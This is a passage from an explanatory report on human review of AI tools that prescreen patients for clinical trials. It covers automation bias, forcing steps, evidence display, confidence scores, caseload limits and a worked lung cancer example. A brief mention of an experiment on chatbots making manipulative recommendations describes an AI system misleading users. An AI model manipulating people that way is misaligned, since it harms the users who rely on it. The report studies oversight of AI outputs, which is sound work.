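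Parikh's findings are consistent with the laboratory experiments, and here the comparison included staff working without AI. He reports that staff who used the AI performed worse than those who did not when it was badly wrong, which he attributes to automation bias. When the AI was right but staff were sceptical, the combination did worse than the AI alone. Parikh calls this confirmation bias, the habit of favouring what one already believes, and in practice it is under-reliance. The same team trusted the same tool too much on some criteria and too little on others.

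A single instruction to trust the AI more, or less, would therefore have made part of the work worse. Coordinators need to know on which criteria their tool is reliable, and a hospital can tell them only if it measures accuracy for each criterion. An overall figure of 76% would not have shown the harm on performance status.

Mendel.ai, the vendor, funded the study. The university states that the company had no role in the design, data collection, analysis or interpretation, though Parikh thanks the company's team for their support. Some of the findings are unflattering to the product, including the loss on performance status, which makes biased reporting less likely. The study still needs to be repeated at a second centre by researchers without the company's funding.

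Parikh estimates that a busy cancer centre could use such a system to screen 10 to 20 additional patients a week, and so offer a trial to at least one more patient a day. This is a projection, because the study used past records. The gain also cannot come from faster work, because staff spent about 37 minutes on each chart with or without AI. Parikh thinks they stopped searching for information and spent that time checking the AI's answers, which may have protected them from relying on it too much.

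If he is right, the review worked partly because it took time. In the RECTIFIER trial, review was quick and many more patients were screened in the same hours, but there is no published measure of the errors caught. The other trial found a gain in accuracy but no time saved. A hospital that buys a matching tool will probably want both speed and accuracy, and neither trial shows that it can expect them together.

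## Choosing which cases a person reviews

Staff in Parikh's trial spent about 37 minutes on each chart. Reviewing 1,000 charts at that pace would take more than 600 hours, so a hospital has to decide which charts a person reviews and which it leaves to the software. That choice also determines which of the software's errors anyone can catch.

### Four ways to divide the work

In the running example, the tool flags 325 of 1,000 patients and leaves out 675, including 9 who are eligible. A hospital could have a coordinator review all 1,000 so that a person checks every suggestion, but only one in 75 of the exclusions is wrong. After hundreds of correct exclusions, the coordinator could easily overlook a wrong one, as the breast screening readers overlooked cancers that the AI had missed.

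Reviewing only the AI's matches removes two-thirds of the work. Staff in the RECTIFIER trial reviewed cases this way. The reviewer checks every false match but never sees the nine eligible patients the AI missed. This approach is easier to defend for a trial with a risky treatment and plenty of candidates than for a rare-disease trial that needs every patient it can find.

A third option is to also review the undecided patients, those for whom the tool could not tell whether they met some criterion. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* cites studies in which earlier matching systems left 20% to 25% of patients undecided. If the tool in the example leaves 200 undecided and counts them all among its 675 exclusions, the reviewer's list grows from 325 to 525. The reviewer can then recover an eligible patient whose record has a gap, but not one whose record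 the tool misread as definitely failing a criterion, because that patient is not on the list.

The hospital can also let the AI accept patients it rates as clearly eligible, reject those it rates as clearly ineligible, and send only the rest to a person. If the AI is wrong about a case it treats as clear, no reviewer sees the error, and only wrongly accepted patients get a later check.

The table gives the workload at two review speeds. The faster, 9 minutes per patient, is the average that *Real-world validation of a multimodal LLM-powered pipeline* (Callies, Bodinier and colleagues, 2025) reports for users of a matching tool at 30 American research sites. The slower, 37 minutes, comes from Parikh's trial. The last row assumes that the tool refers 38.1% of cases to a person, as a system at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York did.

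| What a person reviews | Charts | Hours at 9 minutes | Hours at 37 minutes | Errors that no reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every patient | 1,000 | 150 | 617 | None |
| Matches only | 325 | 49 | 200 | All 9 missed matches |
| Matches and unknowns | 525 | 79 | 324 | Missed matches that the tool excluded with a definite wrong answer |
| Unclear cases only | 381 | 57 | 235 | False and missed matches that the tool treated as clear |

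### When the AI settles the clear cases

Memorial Sloan Kettering's system, MSK-MATCH, has the best published figures for this last arrangement. It combines a language model with a curated knowledge base of cancer trials and explains each prediction using the patient's documents. *AI-assisted workflow enables rapid, high-fidelity breast cancer clinical trial eligibility prescreening* (Rosenthal, Hahesy and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on past records from 731 patients across six breast cancer trials. The system resolved 61.9% of cases automatically and sent the other 38.1% to a person. The full workflow, including human review, had an accuracy of 98.6%, a sensitivity of 98.4% and a specificity of 98.7%, which matched or exceeded the performance of people alone and the AI alone.

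At those rates, the process in the running example would wrongly exclude about 2 of the 100 eligible patients and wrongly match about 12 of the 900 ineligible ones. But the rates cover automatic and reviewed cases together. If all the errors were in the cases the software decided alone, its error rate there would be about 2.3%, compared with 1.4% overall. A hospital considering this arrangement should ask for the error rate in the automatic group, split into wrong matches and wrong exclusions.

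It should also ask what the reviewers did. With the AI's explanations already filled in, the time for a referred case fell from 20 minutes to 43 seconds. In that time a reviewer can read an explanation and perhaps the passage behind it, but can't search the record for a fact the explanation leaves out, such as the drug intolerance in the heart failure patient's cardiology letter. The accuracy figures suggest that such short reviews did little harm on these records, but they might do more at a hospital with messier notes.

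The study was retrospective and nobody's chance of joining a trial depended on the reviewers' answers, so it cannot show how coordinators would perform after months of 43-second reviews with a clinic waiting for their answers. It also cannot show whether the rule for sorting clear cases from unclear ones would still work if the notes changed or the trial concerned another disease.

It also cannot show that more patients would enrol. In *Improving Identification and Enrollment in HR+/HER2− Breast Cancer Trials Using AI*, Liu, Gong and colleagues loosened their tool's criteria to avoid missing matches and had experts check the longer list. They identified more candidates, but consent and enrolment did not rise in proportion.

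### When the record has gaps

Cleveland Clinic tested human review of both matches and uncertain cases on live records. According to the clinic's *AI Can Reliably Unlock EHR Data to Determine Clinical Trial Eligibility*, its AI system assessed 1,476 patients for a trial in transthyretin amyloidosis, a disease in which a misfolded protein builds up in the heart. The system marked each of 32 criteria as accept, reject, borderline or missing information. Patients who met every criterion were complete matches. Those who met all but one or two were partial matches if the remaining answers were missing, and borderline matches if those answers were borderline. A study investigator reviewed every patient in all three groups.

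The investigators confirmed 43 of these 46 patients as suitable. Only 4 of the 46 were complete matches, so reviewing complete matches alone would have missed the other 39 suitable patients. This is a strong argument for reviewing unknowns. The investigators also turned down some patients for reasons outside the protocol, such as advanced dementia, which no rule about eligibility criteria would have caught.

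Physicians then checked a random sample of 200 rejected patients and agreed with 198 of the rejections. The clinic presents this as a negative predictive value of 99%, meaning that 99% of rejections were right. It is less reassuring as a count of patients. One per cent of the 1,446 reported rejections is about 14 people, beside 43 whom the system found, so it may have missed a quarter of those who were suitable. With only two errors in the sample, the true number could plausibly lie anywhere between 2 and 52. (The clinic's matches and rejections add up to 16 more than the patients it processed, but this hardly changes the estimate.)

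The limit of two missing answers may explain some of the misses. A patient with three missing answers was in none of the groups the investigators reviewed, and so presumably counted as rejected. A hospital that copies this rule should check whether it excludes patients with short records.

Rereading the chart doesn't help when the missing fact was never written down. In such cases, TrialTriage emails the investigator, sends a second request after 24 hours, and refers the patient for manual review if 48 hours pass without a reply. That last step is worth copying, because an unanswered question should never exclude a patient by default.

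The evidence for the rest is thin. TrialTriage classified all 90 test cases correctly, but three language models had invented those cases, each two or three sentences long, around the same seven criteria that the system's rules apply. Even so, the rules at first disagreed with the answer key on more than half of one model's cases, because they matched "pancreatic adenocarcinoma" but not "pancreatic cancer". The developer corrected this before the final count. He tried the email exchange on only six cases and played the investigator himself. Four of his replies settled the case and two contained no useful information. A real investigator with 200 undecided patients might well stop replying.

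### Sorting criteria by harm and by error rate

All four arrangements treat a patient as one case, but the tool makes errors on individual criteria. A coordinator can save time by checking some criteria closely and leaving others to the software. Callies and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on synthetic patients in which a language model alone found half of the eligible patients. When experts checked about a tenth of the criteria, the model and experts together found all the eligible patients, and 71% of their matches were correct.

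To choose which criteria a person should check, the hospital needs to know how often the AI gets each one wrong and how much harm the error does. Suppose the AI wrongly clears 1% of the 325 flagged patients on a dangerous drug intolerance and 10% on distance from the clinic. That is about 3 patients and 33 patients, respectively. The coordinator's time is still better spent checking for the intolerance, because the distance errors lead only to some wasted telephone calls.

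The harm from an AI error also depends on whether a later step catches it. If the AI misreads a kidney function result, formal screening will usually correct the mistake, because the protocol calls for a new blood test. But a past drug reaction may never come up again unless someone asks about it, so the prescreening check for it has to be more thorough.

The best clue to where the AI errs comes from PANCR-AI, a French study by Claessens, Simon and colleagues (2026), *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer*. Two oncologists independently judged 341 patient-trial pairs, a third resolved their disagreements, and three language models judged the same pairs from the same case summaries. The longer a criterion was, in words or characters, the more often the models disagreed with the oncologists. No other feature of the criteria significantly predicted disagreement.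 The models also did poorly on past medical events and on recent conditions that had since resolved.

Length probably matters because a long criterion combines several conditions in one sentence, often with an exception or a time limit that reverses the answer. The hospital can give such a criterion to a person to review, or split it into separate questions if someone checks that together they still mean the same as the original. The study covered only 85 patients and 12 trials at one centre, so length is a reason to look more closely at a criterion, but the hospital still needs to measure errors on it.

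Broad labels such as "laboratory" or "medical history" may be less useful than expected for choosing which cases a person reviews. Callies and colleagues found accuracy between 84% and 89% for seven of their eight categories, and 97% for practical matters such as attending visits. Their figure for performance status, the measure on which staff in Parikh's trial did worse with AI, is based on only 32 answers. A vendor's average accuracy for a category is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on a particular criterion in a particular trial.

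People have weak spots too. In the TrialTriage evaluation, five experienced reviewers classified 30 short cases, and two of them passed an 83-year-old patient although the age limit was 80. Ordinary code does this kind of comparison better than a person or a language model. Applied to criteria already mentioned, the sorting might look like this:

| Criterion | If the answer is wrong | Where the AI or a person may err | Who decides at prescreening |
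|---|---|---|---|
| Age between 18 and 90 | An unnecessary call, or a lost patient | People overlook limits | Code, from the date of birth |
| Ejection fraction measured in the past 24 months | An unnecessary call, or a lost patient | The scan took place at another hospital | Code if a result is on file, otherwise a coordinator |
| Intolerance of SGLT2 inhibitors | The patient may receive a drug she had to stop | The fact is in an old letter | A coordinator, who searches the record for every match |
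| Performance status in a cancer trial | An unfit patient enrols, or a fit one loses the chance | Notes describe the patient without giving a grade | A clinician who knows the patient |

### Testing the AI's confidence

Many tools can rate the AI's confidence in each suggestion and send people only the doubtful cases. TrialGPT 2.0, described by Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026) in *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching*, gives a confidence estimate with each recommendation and lists missing information separately. Leach, Klusty and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an AI Reasoning-Enabled System for Patient-Clinical Trial Matching*, describe a University of Kentucky prototype that labels its confidence with words such as "medium". They propose that reviewers concentrate on high-certainty matches and ambiguous cases. In their test on 30 synthetic patients, the system answered "not eligible"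 in 25,192 of 28,575 assessments, so the plan would leave these answers, 88% of the total, without review. They did not test whether the answers labeled as certain were correct more often.

A language model's stated confidence is useful for choosing which cases a person reviews only if it matches the model's accuracy. For example, answers marked 95% certain should be right about 95% of the time. The two aren't guaranteed to match, because the model produces its confidence rating in the same way as its answer. A convincing explanation doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. In a study that Callies and colleagues cite, clinicians found the model's reasoning coherent for 97% of its correct decisions and 75% of its incorrect ones.

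Some designers use agreement between several models instead. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) does this for a related task, choosing which registered trials to include in a literature review. The system accepts a unanimous yes or no, and a person reviews the trials on which the models still disagree after several rounds. In patient matching, though, if the models all read the same extracts and those extracts omit a cardiology letter, every model will miss it and they may still agree about the patient.

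In the running example, suppose the hospital wants to automatically exclude the 500 patients the tool is most certain about, out of the 675 it left out. If the tool's confidence carries no information, those 500 will contain about 7 of the 9 missed matches, the same proportion as the rest. If its confidence is a good guide, they may contain 1 or none. The screen would look the same in both cases, so the hospital needs a test to tell them apart.

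To tell them apart, the hospital takes past patients for whom experts have already determined eligibility, groups the tool's answers by stated confidence and counts the errors in each group. It should do this separately for matches and exclusions, because a tool can be reliable about one and overconfident about the other. The test needs more cases than people often expect. If experts check 300 confident exclusions and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, or 5 lost patients among the 500. The hospital should repeat the test for a new model version or a trial with very different criteria.

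There may also be no usable threshold. Callies and colleagues found no single cutoff for treating a criterion as settled, partly because coordinators were reluctant to exclude anyone without looking further themselves. They also tried using the number or percentage of failed criteria to judge whether a patient was eligible, but no version balanced false and missed matches acceptably.

### Sixty hours of staff time

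Suppose the hospital reviews only the matches and its coordinators have 60 hours. At 9 minutes per patient, reviewing the 325 flagged patients takes 49 hours, which leaves 11 hours, enough for another 75 charts. At 37 minutes per patient, the same review would take 200 hours, so the coordinators get through only 97 patients. If they take the charts in no particular order, they will reach about 27 of the 91 eligible patients on the list.

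Total review time therefore depends on the minutes per chart, and published figures vary widely. In a prospective study summarised in *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, automated processing and clinical review together took about 30 minutes, compared with 120 by hand. At 30 minutes each, the 325 patients would take about 163 hours.

The 9-minute figure is probably optimistic for a large hospital. Most patients in that study had a single uploaded file, and half of the files were shorter than about 12 pages. The claimed 80% saving comes from comparing the results with a 2012 study of manual screening, since nobody timed the same charts both ways. The median review took 5.5 minutes, but a minority of long charts took up much of the time, so a manager who planned with the median would set aside 30 hours for work that takes 49. It would be safest for the hospital to time its own coordinators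 on 20 or 30 charts before choosing an arrangement.

If a review really takes 37 minutes, 325 charts would take 200 hours, and coordinators have 60. Most flagged patients are ineligible, so a coordinator who checks the most likely reason for exclusion first can often stop early. If each of the 234 false matches took 5 minutes and each of the 91 eligible patients took the full 37, the total would fall to 76 hours. The worst response would be to say nothing and let coordinators try to fit all the charts into 60 hours. They would have 11 minutes for each, and the hospital would still report that a person had reviewed every match.

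That is still 16 hours more than staff have available. The hospital can find more staff time, give up careful checking of the low-harm criteria, or run fewer patients through the tool. With 60 hours of staff time, and 37 minutes needed for each chart, it can properly review the matches from about 300 patients at a time. The software was bought to screen 1,000, so the other patients would have to wait, but a queue is easier for the hospital to notice than hurried reviews.

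### Whether the AI may exclude patients alone

Automatic exclusion is hard to avoid altogether. Confirming all 675 exclusions would take a person 101 hours at the faster speed and 416 at the slower, and they would mostly agree with the tool. Manual screening also misses eligible people. Cleveland Clinic's investigators judged 30 patients ready to recruit, and routine screening had failed to find 29 of them in the previous 90 days. If a hospital screens far fewer patients because a person must confirm everything, eligible people lose out that way too.

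These tools seem to go wrong most often on exclusions. In the data from Callies and colleagues, more than 80% of the mislabelled answers came from patients whom the AI had labelled ineligible. When the AI marked an exclusion criterion as applying, users agreed only 59% of the time. Some of this may reflect cautious coordinators rather than a bad tool. But the users' corrections served as the answer key, so any wrong answer a user accepted counted as right, and the true error rate could be higher.

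The French results are harder to dismiss because PANCR-AI treated every unknown as a pass, which should have kept unknowns from excluding eligible patients. Judging by the sensitivities that Claessens and colleagues report, each of the three models still missed between 14 and 30 of 180 eligible pairings (their table appears to print these counts in the wrong column). Each miss was therefore a definite wrong answer, and a hospital that reviewed only matches and unknowns would have seen none of them.

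Clinicians can be fully involved in every case when there are few cases. At a tumour board in Chicago, TrialGPT 2.0 and the clinicians searched for trials separately, and the board then considered both lists, so each search could catch trials the other had missed. The tool contributed 69% of the trials that the board recommended. But Fang and colleagues report only 27 cases in six months, and the clinicians did a complete search for each.

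For 1,000 patients, it is better to limit the grounds on which the software may exclude someone without human review. It can safely exclude a patient whose date of birth is outside the age limits. Relying on a language model's reading of free text is much less safe, especially if the patient passes every other criterion, because a single mistake is then enough to exclude them. If the tool wrongly fails patients on 2% of criteria and its errors are independent, it will wrongly fail the same patient on two particular criteria only once in 2,500 times. Errors cluster in difficult records, so the real rate will be higher, but patients excluded on a single free-text criterion are still the ones most worth reviewing.

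At 9 minutes a chart, staff could review 75 charts in the 11 spare hours. An exclusion audit, which checks a random sample of the patients the AI ruled out, would have to cover the rest. At 37 minutes a chart, there are no spare hours. A hospital that excludes patients automatically and has no time to check any of those exclusions cannot know how many eligible people it is turning away.

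## Designing the review so that the record is checked

The order of the review steps and the layout of the screen strongly affect whether a coordinator checks the patient's record or only the AI's account of it. Researchers have tested some of these design choices, mostly in other tasks such as diagnosis, meal planning and data entry, but the rest are supported only by reasoning.

### Judging before the AI's answer appears

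A forcing step is a required action that interrupts automatic acceptance. The obvious one is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. In the experiment that later work usually cites, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021, *To Trust or to Think*) showed photographs of meals to 199 people recruited online and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

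In some versions of the task, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. Others added a forcing step, in which participants had to choose first and could then revise, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. When the AI was wrong, participants picked the right ingredient 49% of the time without the AI, 8% with the suggestion and explanation shown immediately, and 27% with a forcing step. Participants who had the AI followed its wrong suggestion in 64% of cases without a forcing step and 48% with one.

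The forcing steps therefore recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. Overall accuracy was about the same, at 57% with a forcing step and 56% without. Since the AI was right on about three-quarters of the meals, these averages imply that participants did slightly worse on correct suggestions with a forcing step, at about 67% compared with 72%. This estimate is rough, but it is consistent with under-reliance on the AI.

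The experiment found no difference between the three forcing steps, so it gives no reason to think that judging first works better than a 30-second wait. But judging first has the advantage of recording what the coordinator thought before seeing the AI's answer.

In a more recent study, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026, Vejandla and colleagues tested three forcing steps in psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants. According to the summary by Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) in *AI Watchdog*, the steps did not reduce the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced, particularly among participants low in "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

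The results may differ because someone who doubts the AI's view of a meal can check the photograph again, while someone who doubts a prediction of violence has no such fact to look up. If so, judging first should help with a test result or a treatment date, but much less with performance status, where the notes often contain no definite answer. Neither study tested this explanation.

If a coordinator has to read the whole chart and judge eligibility before seeing anything from the AI, the tool saves no time. A faster arrangement hides the AI's answer but shows the passages it retrieved. The coordinator then doesn't have to search the chart and still forms an independent view, but depends on the AI to find the relevant passages.

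Agreement between the coordinator and the AI can also mislead. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted AI triage recommendations more and accepted them more often when the recommendations matched their own judgement. A coordinator who misreads a date and then sees the AI give the same date will be more confident in the wrong answer. The form should ask for the source and date of the deciding fact even when the coordinator and the AI agree.

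Managers can make the record unreliable by using it to appraise staff. Greengrass (2026) argues in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* that a record of a clinician's reasoning helps the clinician learn only if they can express doubt without fear of being judged for it. Coordinators who expect their first answers to count against them have good reason to enter "unknown" whenever they hesitate.

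Adding several forcing steps at once may work no better than adding one. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two questions with 214 people who reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task. A question about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not add to mental effort. A second question, about what would happen if a step changed, seemed to add nothing and may have done harm, although participants thought it was the more helpful of the two. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' own experiment, a timely warning reduced the share of manipulative chatbot recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, which did not differ reliably from either. The experiment had 150 participants in five groups, so it could have missed a modest effect. Still, there is little evidence for a compulsory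 free-text box, which would add considerable work for reviewers.

Reviewers may resist even one step. Buçinca's participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced their overreliance on AI. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in high-stakes work to be more tolerant, which is plausible but only an opinion.

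### The passage, its date and anything that contradicts it

Next, the screen should show the coordinator the evidence, including at least the original passage, a link to the full document, and the document's date and author. An AI summary is not a substitute, because it may repeat the mistake the coordinator is supposed to find.

Showing the source helps, but people still miss errors that are in front of them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each screen showed the report's table and a figure for a stated year and category of emissions. Participants caught 82% of the errors in which the digits were wrong, and about 77% of those in which the figure came from another year or category in the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that required applying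 the rules for which figures count, although those rules were on the same screen.

An outdated laboratory result is much like a figure from the wrong year. If coordinators did as well as these participants, they would miss nearly one in four such errors even with the right result in view. The participants were not clinicians, but they had only one table to read, whereas a patient's results may be spread across several systems. The 31% is another reason to split a rule with exceptions into separate questions.

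The passage the AI selects can be genuine but misleading, so the screen should also show other evidence on the same point. For laboratory results, an ordinary database query can list every result for the test in date order and mark each as preliminary, final or corrected. For free text, a keyword search can list every note that mentions the drug or symptom. These searches should run separately from the language model, because a model that missed a document the first time may miss it again when asked for contradictory evidence.

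When a search finds nothing, the screen should list which types of document were searched and which were not. Greengrass makes the same point about diagnosis, where the absence of an alert is not evidence that the patient does not have the disease. In the case of the heart failure patient with the unread cardiology letter, the coordinator would have known where to look next if the screen had shown that the search covered only progress notes.

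All this takes work to build and gives the coordinator more to read, and nobody has measured how many additional errors it catches. The case for it is that a coordinator can't tell that a result is out of date without seeing the newer one.

### When explanations help

Explanations can lead reviewers to trust a matching tool too much. Most tools provide them, and vendors often present them as a safeguard. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people seldom weigh each explanation on its merits and instead form a general view of the AI's competence, which the mere presence of an explanation raises. Their experiment can't confirm this, because every version with AI included an explanation, but other studies have reported similar effects. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite work by Schemmer and colleagues in which explanations could increase acceptance of wrong recommendations. *Who Does What?*, a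 paper on the roles people assign to language models, cites a finding by Steyvers and colleagues that explanations lead users to overestimate the accuracy of a model's answers.

Greengrass points out that an opaque system produces its explanation as a separate output, which may not describe how it reached the answer. A coordinator therefore has to verify both the answer and the explanation, even if the explanation is convincing.

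In five studies with 731 participants, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone, as reported by Poonsiriwong and colleagues. Designers can test a tool's explanations against this condition. Suppose the tool writes that a patient "completed prior therapy and has had an adequate interval". To check this, the coordinator has to find the last treatment and count the days, which is the whole task. An explanation that gives the drug and the date of the last infusion, with a link to the infusion record, is better even though it contains no reasoning, because the coordinator can check it in seconds.

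Some designers go further and withhold part of the explanation so that readers must work out the rest. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, showing the complete solution reduced it more. A hospital has no reason to withhold part of a pathology report to keep its coordinators alert.

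The wording of the AI's answer also affects people's decisions. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical or police help to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI made recommendations, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI gave the same information as a descriptive flag, without a recommendation, they kept to their original, unbiased decisions.

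For prescreening, this suggests replacing "eligible" with a statement such as "last infusion 42 days before the planned first dose". The coordinator then has to compare the statement with the criterion. The experiment concerned prejudice in emergency decisions, so it is only weak evidence about treatment dates, but the change is easy to make. A descriptive statement can still be false, so it needs its source beside it.

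### Confidence scores and warnings

Confidence scores may not be a reliable way to tell coordinators when to be careful. In one version of Buçinca's task, participants saw the AI's confidence whenever it was low, and they did no better than with the explanation alone. Greengrass warns that a confidence display may falsely reassure people if it doesn't account for missing data. For example, a tool may show high confidence that a report gives a certain result without having received the laboratory's later correction.

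A warning from outside the tool has worked better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 physicians who already had training in AI. The same group's earlier trial had found that flawed advice lowered trained physicians' scores by 14 points. In the new trial, the physicians worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

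The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, meant to set realistic expectations, and a numerical rating for each case with a traffic-light colour. The rating averaged the judgements of three other language models from different families. Assessors scored each physician's reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. The group shown the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

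This is the best evidence that a warning signal helps clinicians who use a language model, though it is still a preprint. The true gain could be large enough to make up nearly all the loss seen in the earlier trial, or too small to justify running three more models on every patient. The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show whether the general accuracy figure contributed anything. The 7.6 points are an overall difference, so a green light may still have led some physicians to accept a wrong recommendation.

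A written case contains all the facts a model needs to judge a recommendation, but the decisive fact in a patient's record may be in a document that none of the models has read. A hospital that copies the design should at least have the additional models search more of the record than the first one did. It could also show only the amber and red lights, though the trial did not test this.

Frequent warnings lose their effect. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite computer security research in which people gradually stopped noticing repeated warnings, although changing the warnings' appearance slowed this. Suppose a tool answers 1,000 criterion-level questions and gets 20 wrong, and a warning appears for 90% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. The coordinator sees 67 warnings, of which 18 are justified. After a week, some coordinators will correctly conclude that warnings are usually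 false. A hospital can reserve warnings for criteria on which an error is dangerous, and tell coordinators in advance how often to expect a false warning.

### One criterion at a time

A matching tool ends with a suggestion about the whole patient, and the simplest review form has the coordinator say whether they agree. This is a poor question because the coordinator has to check every criterion to answer it properly, but the form looks the same if they check none. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose comparing the effort of checking with the effort of doing the task alone, and for this question the two are nearly equal.

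A better form asks about each criterion separately, and a fixed rule combines the answers. It hides the tool's overall score until the coordinator has finished, since a high score could influence how they read an unclear passage. No experiment in this literature compares the two forms in trial matching, but Buçinca's results offer some indirect support. When the AI was wrong, forcing steps helped participants identify the right ingredient whether or not they enjoyed effortful thinking. On the full decision, which also required choosing the best replacement, only those who enjoyed effortful thinking clearly benefited. Narrow questions may therefore make a forcing step useful to more staff.

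Asking about each criterion separately requires more entries. In the running example, three criteria for each of the 325 flagged patients require 975 answers, and a protocol with 30 criteria would require nearly 10,000. The coordinator should give separate answers only for the criteria that the hospital has chosen for human review. The form also needs one open question at the end, because a patient can meet every criterion and still be unsuitable, as were the patients with advanced dementia whom Cleveland Clinic's investigators turned down.

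### Making correction as easy as acceptance

Many review screens let the coordinator accept a suggestion with one click but ask for a corrected value, a reason and perhaps a comment when they reject it. Beck and colleagues tested the effect of this imbalance. Half of their participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to find and enter the right one.

Those who had to supply the right figure made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. They also changed fewer correct figures by mistake, so their overall accuracy was no lower (68% compared with 66%), and a fuller statistical analysis found no difference. For trial matching, the increase in wrong acceptances matters more than overall accuracy. If rejecting a match takes extra work, coordinators will accept more false matches, including those that could injure a patient.

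It is better to ask for the same entries whether the coordinator agrees with the AI or corrects it than to stop asking for reasons for corrections, because the hospital needs those reasons to find the tool's faults. The coordinator records the deciding fact, its date and its source before choosing "met", "not met" or "unknown", so agreeing with the AI saves no effort. If the answers differ, the coordinator clicks a reason on a short list. This makes acceptance slower, and nobody has tested whether it prevents the drop in corrections, but it removes the incentive that seems to have caused it.

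Rewards are a weaker remedy. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%, and accuracy did not improve. The bonus was only 75 pence, so a larger one might have done more. Starting with three correct or three incorrect suggestions also made no difference to later answers.

### A second reader

A second reader should see neither the AI's answer nor the first reader's. Beck and colleagues cite research showing that people who correct a machine's suggestions make more systematic errors and fewer random ones than people who work without suggestions. If two coordinators see the same persuasive wrong answer, both may well accept it. Beck and colleagues warn that studies that judge quality by agreement between reviewers may overestimate it for this reason.

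The hospital also has to decide what to do when the readers disagree. The table applies the error rates from the earlier experiment with nurses and physicians to the 325 flagged patients, this time with a second reader. Its figures are based on the optimistic assumption that both readers have the same error rates and make their errors independently.

| Rule | Ineligible patients passed | Eligible patients rejected |
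|---|---|---|
| One reader | 121 | 12 |
| Two readers, both must accept | 63 | 22 |
| Two readers, one acceptance is enough | 179 | 2 |

Requiring both readers to accept a match halves the false matches but nearly doubles the number of eligible patients lost. Disagreements are best settled by going back to the record, but at these rates the readers would disagree about 138 of the 325 patients, and someone would have to recheck each record. Few hospitals could do that for every criterion. A second reading is easiest to justify when it is limited to patients the team is about to call and to a single criterion on which an error could injure the patient and no later step would reveal it.

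The choice of reviewers also matters. In Beck's experiment, people who were more sceptical of AI caught more of its errors, but they also changed correct answers more often. A hospital doesn't need to test its staff's opinions, but it would be unwise to leave all the reviewing to someone who argued for buying the tool.

### Limits on caseload

None of these steps works if the coordinator has no time for them. No trial has tested caseload limits in AI prescreening, and the evidence on time is indirect. Beck and colleagues cite an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people anchored more strongly on an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide. In Beck and colleagues' own data, people who took longer caught more errors once the analysis allowed for other differences, but they also wrongly changed more correct figures. The simple correlation between time and accuracy was close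 to zero. Coordinators need enough time to open the documents, but more time does not guarantee a better review.

The daily limit should therefore be based on how long the review steps take. If a coordinator needs 9 minutes per patient and can concentrate on this work for three hours a day, the limit is 20 patients. Any additional steps have to fit within those three hours. If recording the deciding facts for two criteria adds 3 minutes per patient, the 325 flagged patients need another 16 hours, more than a quarter of the 60 hours in the previous example. Patients above the limit wait in a queue that the investigator can see.

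### One patient and three criteria

An invented lung cancer trial has three eligibility criteria. At least 28 days must pass between the patient's last cancer treatment and the first dose of the trial drug. In the latest valid test, at least 50% of the tumour cells must have PD-L1, a protein that helps predict whether some immunotherapies will work. The patient's ECOG performance status must be 0 or 1, meaning the patient is at most limited in strenuous activity. The tool has flagged a 64-year-old man as meeting all three criteria. A coordinator opens his chart on 12 May, and his first dose is planned for 1 June.

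For the washout period, the screen asks for the man's last cancer treatment and its date. It shows the entries from the infusion and radiotherapy systems, the notes that mention treatment, and a statement that the search covered no records from other hospitals, but it hides the AI's answer. The coordinator opens the infusion record and enters chemotherapy on 20 April. Ordinary code counts 42 days to the planned first dose and marks the criterion as met. The AI's answer, which is the same, then appears. Because the search left out other hospitals, the form adds a question about treatment elsewhere to the script for the phone call.

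For the biomarker criterion, the form requires the latest valid PD-L1 result and its report date. A database query has listed two reports, one from 9 March with a result of 55% and one from 16 March with a result of 40%. The later report is marked as a correction that replaces the first, because a second pathologist had reread the slide. The coordinator opens the later report, enters 40% and 16 March, and marks the criterion as not met.

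The form now shows the AI's answer, which is that the criterion is met, based on a result of 55% from 9 March. The error is easy to understand, because the oncologist quoted the first result in a clinic note and copied it into three later ones, so most of the record supports the wrong figure. Three other models reading the same notes might have accepted the AI's answer. The coordinator clicks "replaced by a later report", and the form stores both answers.

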